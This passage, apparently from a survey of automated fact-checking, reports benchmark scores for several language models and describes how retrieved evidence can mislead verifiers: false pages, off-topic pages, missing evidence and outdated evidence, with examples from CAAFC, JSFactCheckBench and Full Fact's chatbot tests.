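| LLM-jp-4 | 0.474 | 0.741 | 0.675 | 0.618 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.489 | 0.745 | 0.664 | 0.584 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.557 | 0.776 | 0.716 | 0.705 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.593 | 0.761 | 0.726 | 0.707 |

Unlike the Reddit posts in RAGuard, these pages helped every model. But all six models did worse when they had to find the deciding passage in a longer text, and worse still when they had to choose between pages. The second drop was 0.01 to 0.02 for the commercial models and 0.03 to 0.08 for the open ones. Length alone can't explain the second drop, since ten 600-character extracts contain no more text than the single page.

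Niwa and colleagues emphasise that the gap between the best and worst models triples, from 0.08 to 0.25, when the models have to choose the source. These figures are for prompts that omit the reference date. When the prompt includes the date, the gap grows from 0.11 to 0.19.

A real search would probably produce lower scores, because the extracts in this test always included the deciding passage. No model scored above 0.78, even when given only that passage.

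The models were also less accurate on the claims that matter most to the reader. The next table shows the percentage of correct verdicts when the models received the page text.

| Model | Direct answers | Side details | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 56.3 | 68.7 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 69.7 | 75.4 | 5.7 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 71.0 | 74.6 | 3.6 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 64.8 | 72.5 | 7.7 |
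| GPT-5.1 | 70.7 | 74.7 | 4.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 67.0 | 77.0 | 10.0 |

The gap was statistically significant for Llama-3.1-Swallow, Mistral-Nemo-Ja and Sonnet 5. The evidence refuted about the same share of direct answers as of side details, so a different mix of labels doesn't explain the gap. It may arise because the questions came from rumours, so the direct answers concern the disputed point while many side details are ordinary background.

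This weakness is hard to see in overall accuracy because side details outnumber direct answers by about 2.5 to 1. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 74.6%, but three other models did better on direct answers. A reviser that relied on a verifier with this weakness could correct the side details and leave the wrong answer in place.

The open models did much worse when the prompt included the original question and the full answer. With the quoted passage as evidence, LLM-jp-4's score fell from 0.741 to 0.370, and the share of claims it labelled supported rose from 54% to 93%, even though the prompt told it to use the answer only to work out what the claim referred to. GPT-5.1 fell from 0.776 to 0.714, and Sonnet 5 barely changed. The result resembles the finding in Chain-of-Verification that a model checks its draft better when it can't see the draft.

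### Five ways a search can mislead

The simplest problem is that a retrieved page can be false. In one RAGuard example, a post wrongly compared California's job growth with the national average. All the models shown correctly accepted the claim about jobs without the post but rejected it after reading the post.

A page can also be true but about something else. In another RAGuard case, a post mentioned an unrelated cost of $300 million, and a model treated the post as support for a claim about $300 billion. RARR made a similar mistake when it replaced the channel that first broadcast a series with MeTV, based on a listing for reruns. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Lazy Grounding* that true evidence about a related question can also lead search agents to a wrong answer.

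A snippet may mislead the verifier even when it comes from a page on the right subject. For example, one led SAFE to treat *City of God*'s nominations across all awards as if they were all Academy Award nominations.

Sometimes no page contains the answer, and the verifier treats the lack of support as a refutation. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) give an example in *CAAFC*. The claim correctly stated that net interest expense rose by 1.0% between 2017 and 2018. It came from a cruise company's accounts, which show a rise from $267.8 million to $270.4 million. But the claim didn't name the company, and the search returned interest payments by the US government, which had risen by about 16%. The right label is "not settled", but a verifier could easily take the government figure as a contradiction.

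Missing evidence is harder to interpret when the claim is negative. The guidelines for JSFactCheckBench give the example of a claim that Japan's weather agency has not announced that extreme heat will begin in April 2024. If none of the collected pages mentioned such an announcement, annotators labelled the claim supported. This is reasonable when the search would almost certainly have found an announcement, but the label is wrong if there was one and the search missed it.

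Finally, a page that was right when its author wrote it may be wrong now. A 2020 source said there was not yet enough evidence to tell whether ivermectin worked against COVID-19. Trials in 2021 and 2022 then found no meaningful benefit. A verifier with only the older source would leave the claim that ivermectin works unsettled, although later evidence refutes it. The cardiology audit found the reverse problem, where current guidelines contradicted claims that followed other editions.

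### Evidence from the wrong date

Newer evidence is useful for checking the ivermectin claim because the claim is about whether a drug works, but it can be misleading when a claim is about a particular time. The fact-checking system CAAFC (Chronological Actionable Automated Fact-Checker) was meant to handle this problem by collecting dated evidence.

CAAFC splits a claim into parts and finds the original sources that could settle them. It then uses Google's AI search to find information from the date of the claim and from the present. A language model judges each part, and the system writes an explanation with a corrected claim.

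One test claim, published in October 2020, was that Joe and Jill Biden's income had increased recently. The search found that their income rose by 7% in 2023, but also that it was lower in 2020 than in 2019. GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.3 70B accepted the claim because of the rise in 2023. Gemma 3 27B rejected it and proposed that their income had "increased in 2023 after a decrease in 2020". A reviser that used this correction would have added a 2023 event to a 2020 text.

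The verdict prompt probably contributed to the mistake. It includes the claim and the evidence but has no place for the claim's date, so nothing in it shows that "recently" refers to 2020. Without that date, the verifier can make only limited use of the dates in the evidence.

JSFactCheckBench does state the date in the prompt, but this had a modest effect. It changed the macro-F1 score by at most 0.063, and the change was significant for only three of the six models. The test also didn't include the Biden problem. The stated date was the day the researchers collected the pages, so the models never had to judge an old claim using pages from years later.

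In another CAAFC case, the claim was that the US Surgeon General had previously said masks were not effective in preventing the public from catching coronavirus. The dataset labelled this true, and he had written it on Twitter in February 2020. CAAFC's search found that he had discouraged the public from wearing masks early in the pandemic and that officials later reversed the advice. All three models labelled the claim false, although the later reversal doesn't change what he had said.

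Eldifrawi and colleagues attribute this case to the dataset's older evidence, not to a mistake by the models. They removed it from the test, along with the other cases in which all three models agreed with each other but not with the dataset. The search did sometimes reveal a wrong label. DiaHalu, a set of dialogues from which the researchers removed nothing, labels as correct a statement that Michael Jackson had written a song called "Dancing on the Dream", but *Dancing the Dream* is a book of poetry.

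The removals explain the higher scores the researchers report after cleaning the other datasets. On AVeriTeC, a set of 500 real-world claims, CAAFC first scored 78%, or 390 correct verdicts. The researchers then removed 57 claims, and 390 out of the remaining 443 is 88%, the score they report after cleaning. The same calculation reproduces the new scores on the other two cleaned datasets to within rounding. The system's verdicts apparently didn't improve, and the score rose because the removed claims had counted as errors.

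As a check, three master's students compared the two sets of evidence for 100 of these cases and generally preferred the evidence from Google. But they were instructed to judge each claim only by the evidence they preferred, so their agreement can't show whether the claim was true at the time.

### Public chatbots

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested chatbots that the public already uses. Because these tests don't evaluate a separate revision step, they can show which errors reach readers but not whether claim-by-claim checking would have corrected them.

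In one test, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and the royal family. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact wrote about the claims. Publishing a correction therefore doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will find or rely on it.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reported more favourable results. The charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and checked repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central false claim behind some of the more sensitive civic questions.

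The chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. Either an old web page or outdated knowledge from a model's training could cause this, and readers can't tell which from the answer alone. Several chatbots also gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A verifier could make a similar mistake by using a page about England to reject a correct statement about Scotland.
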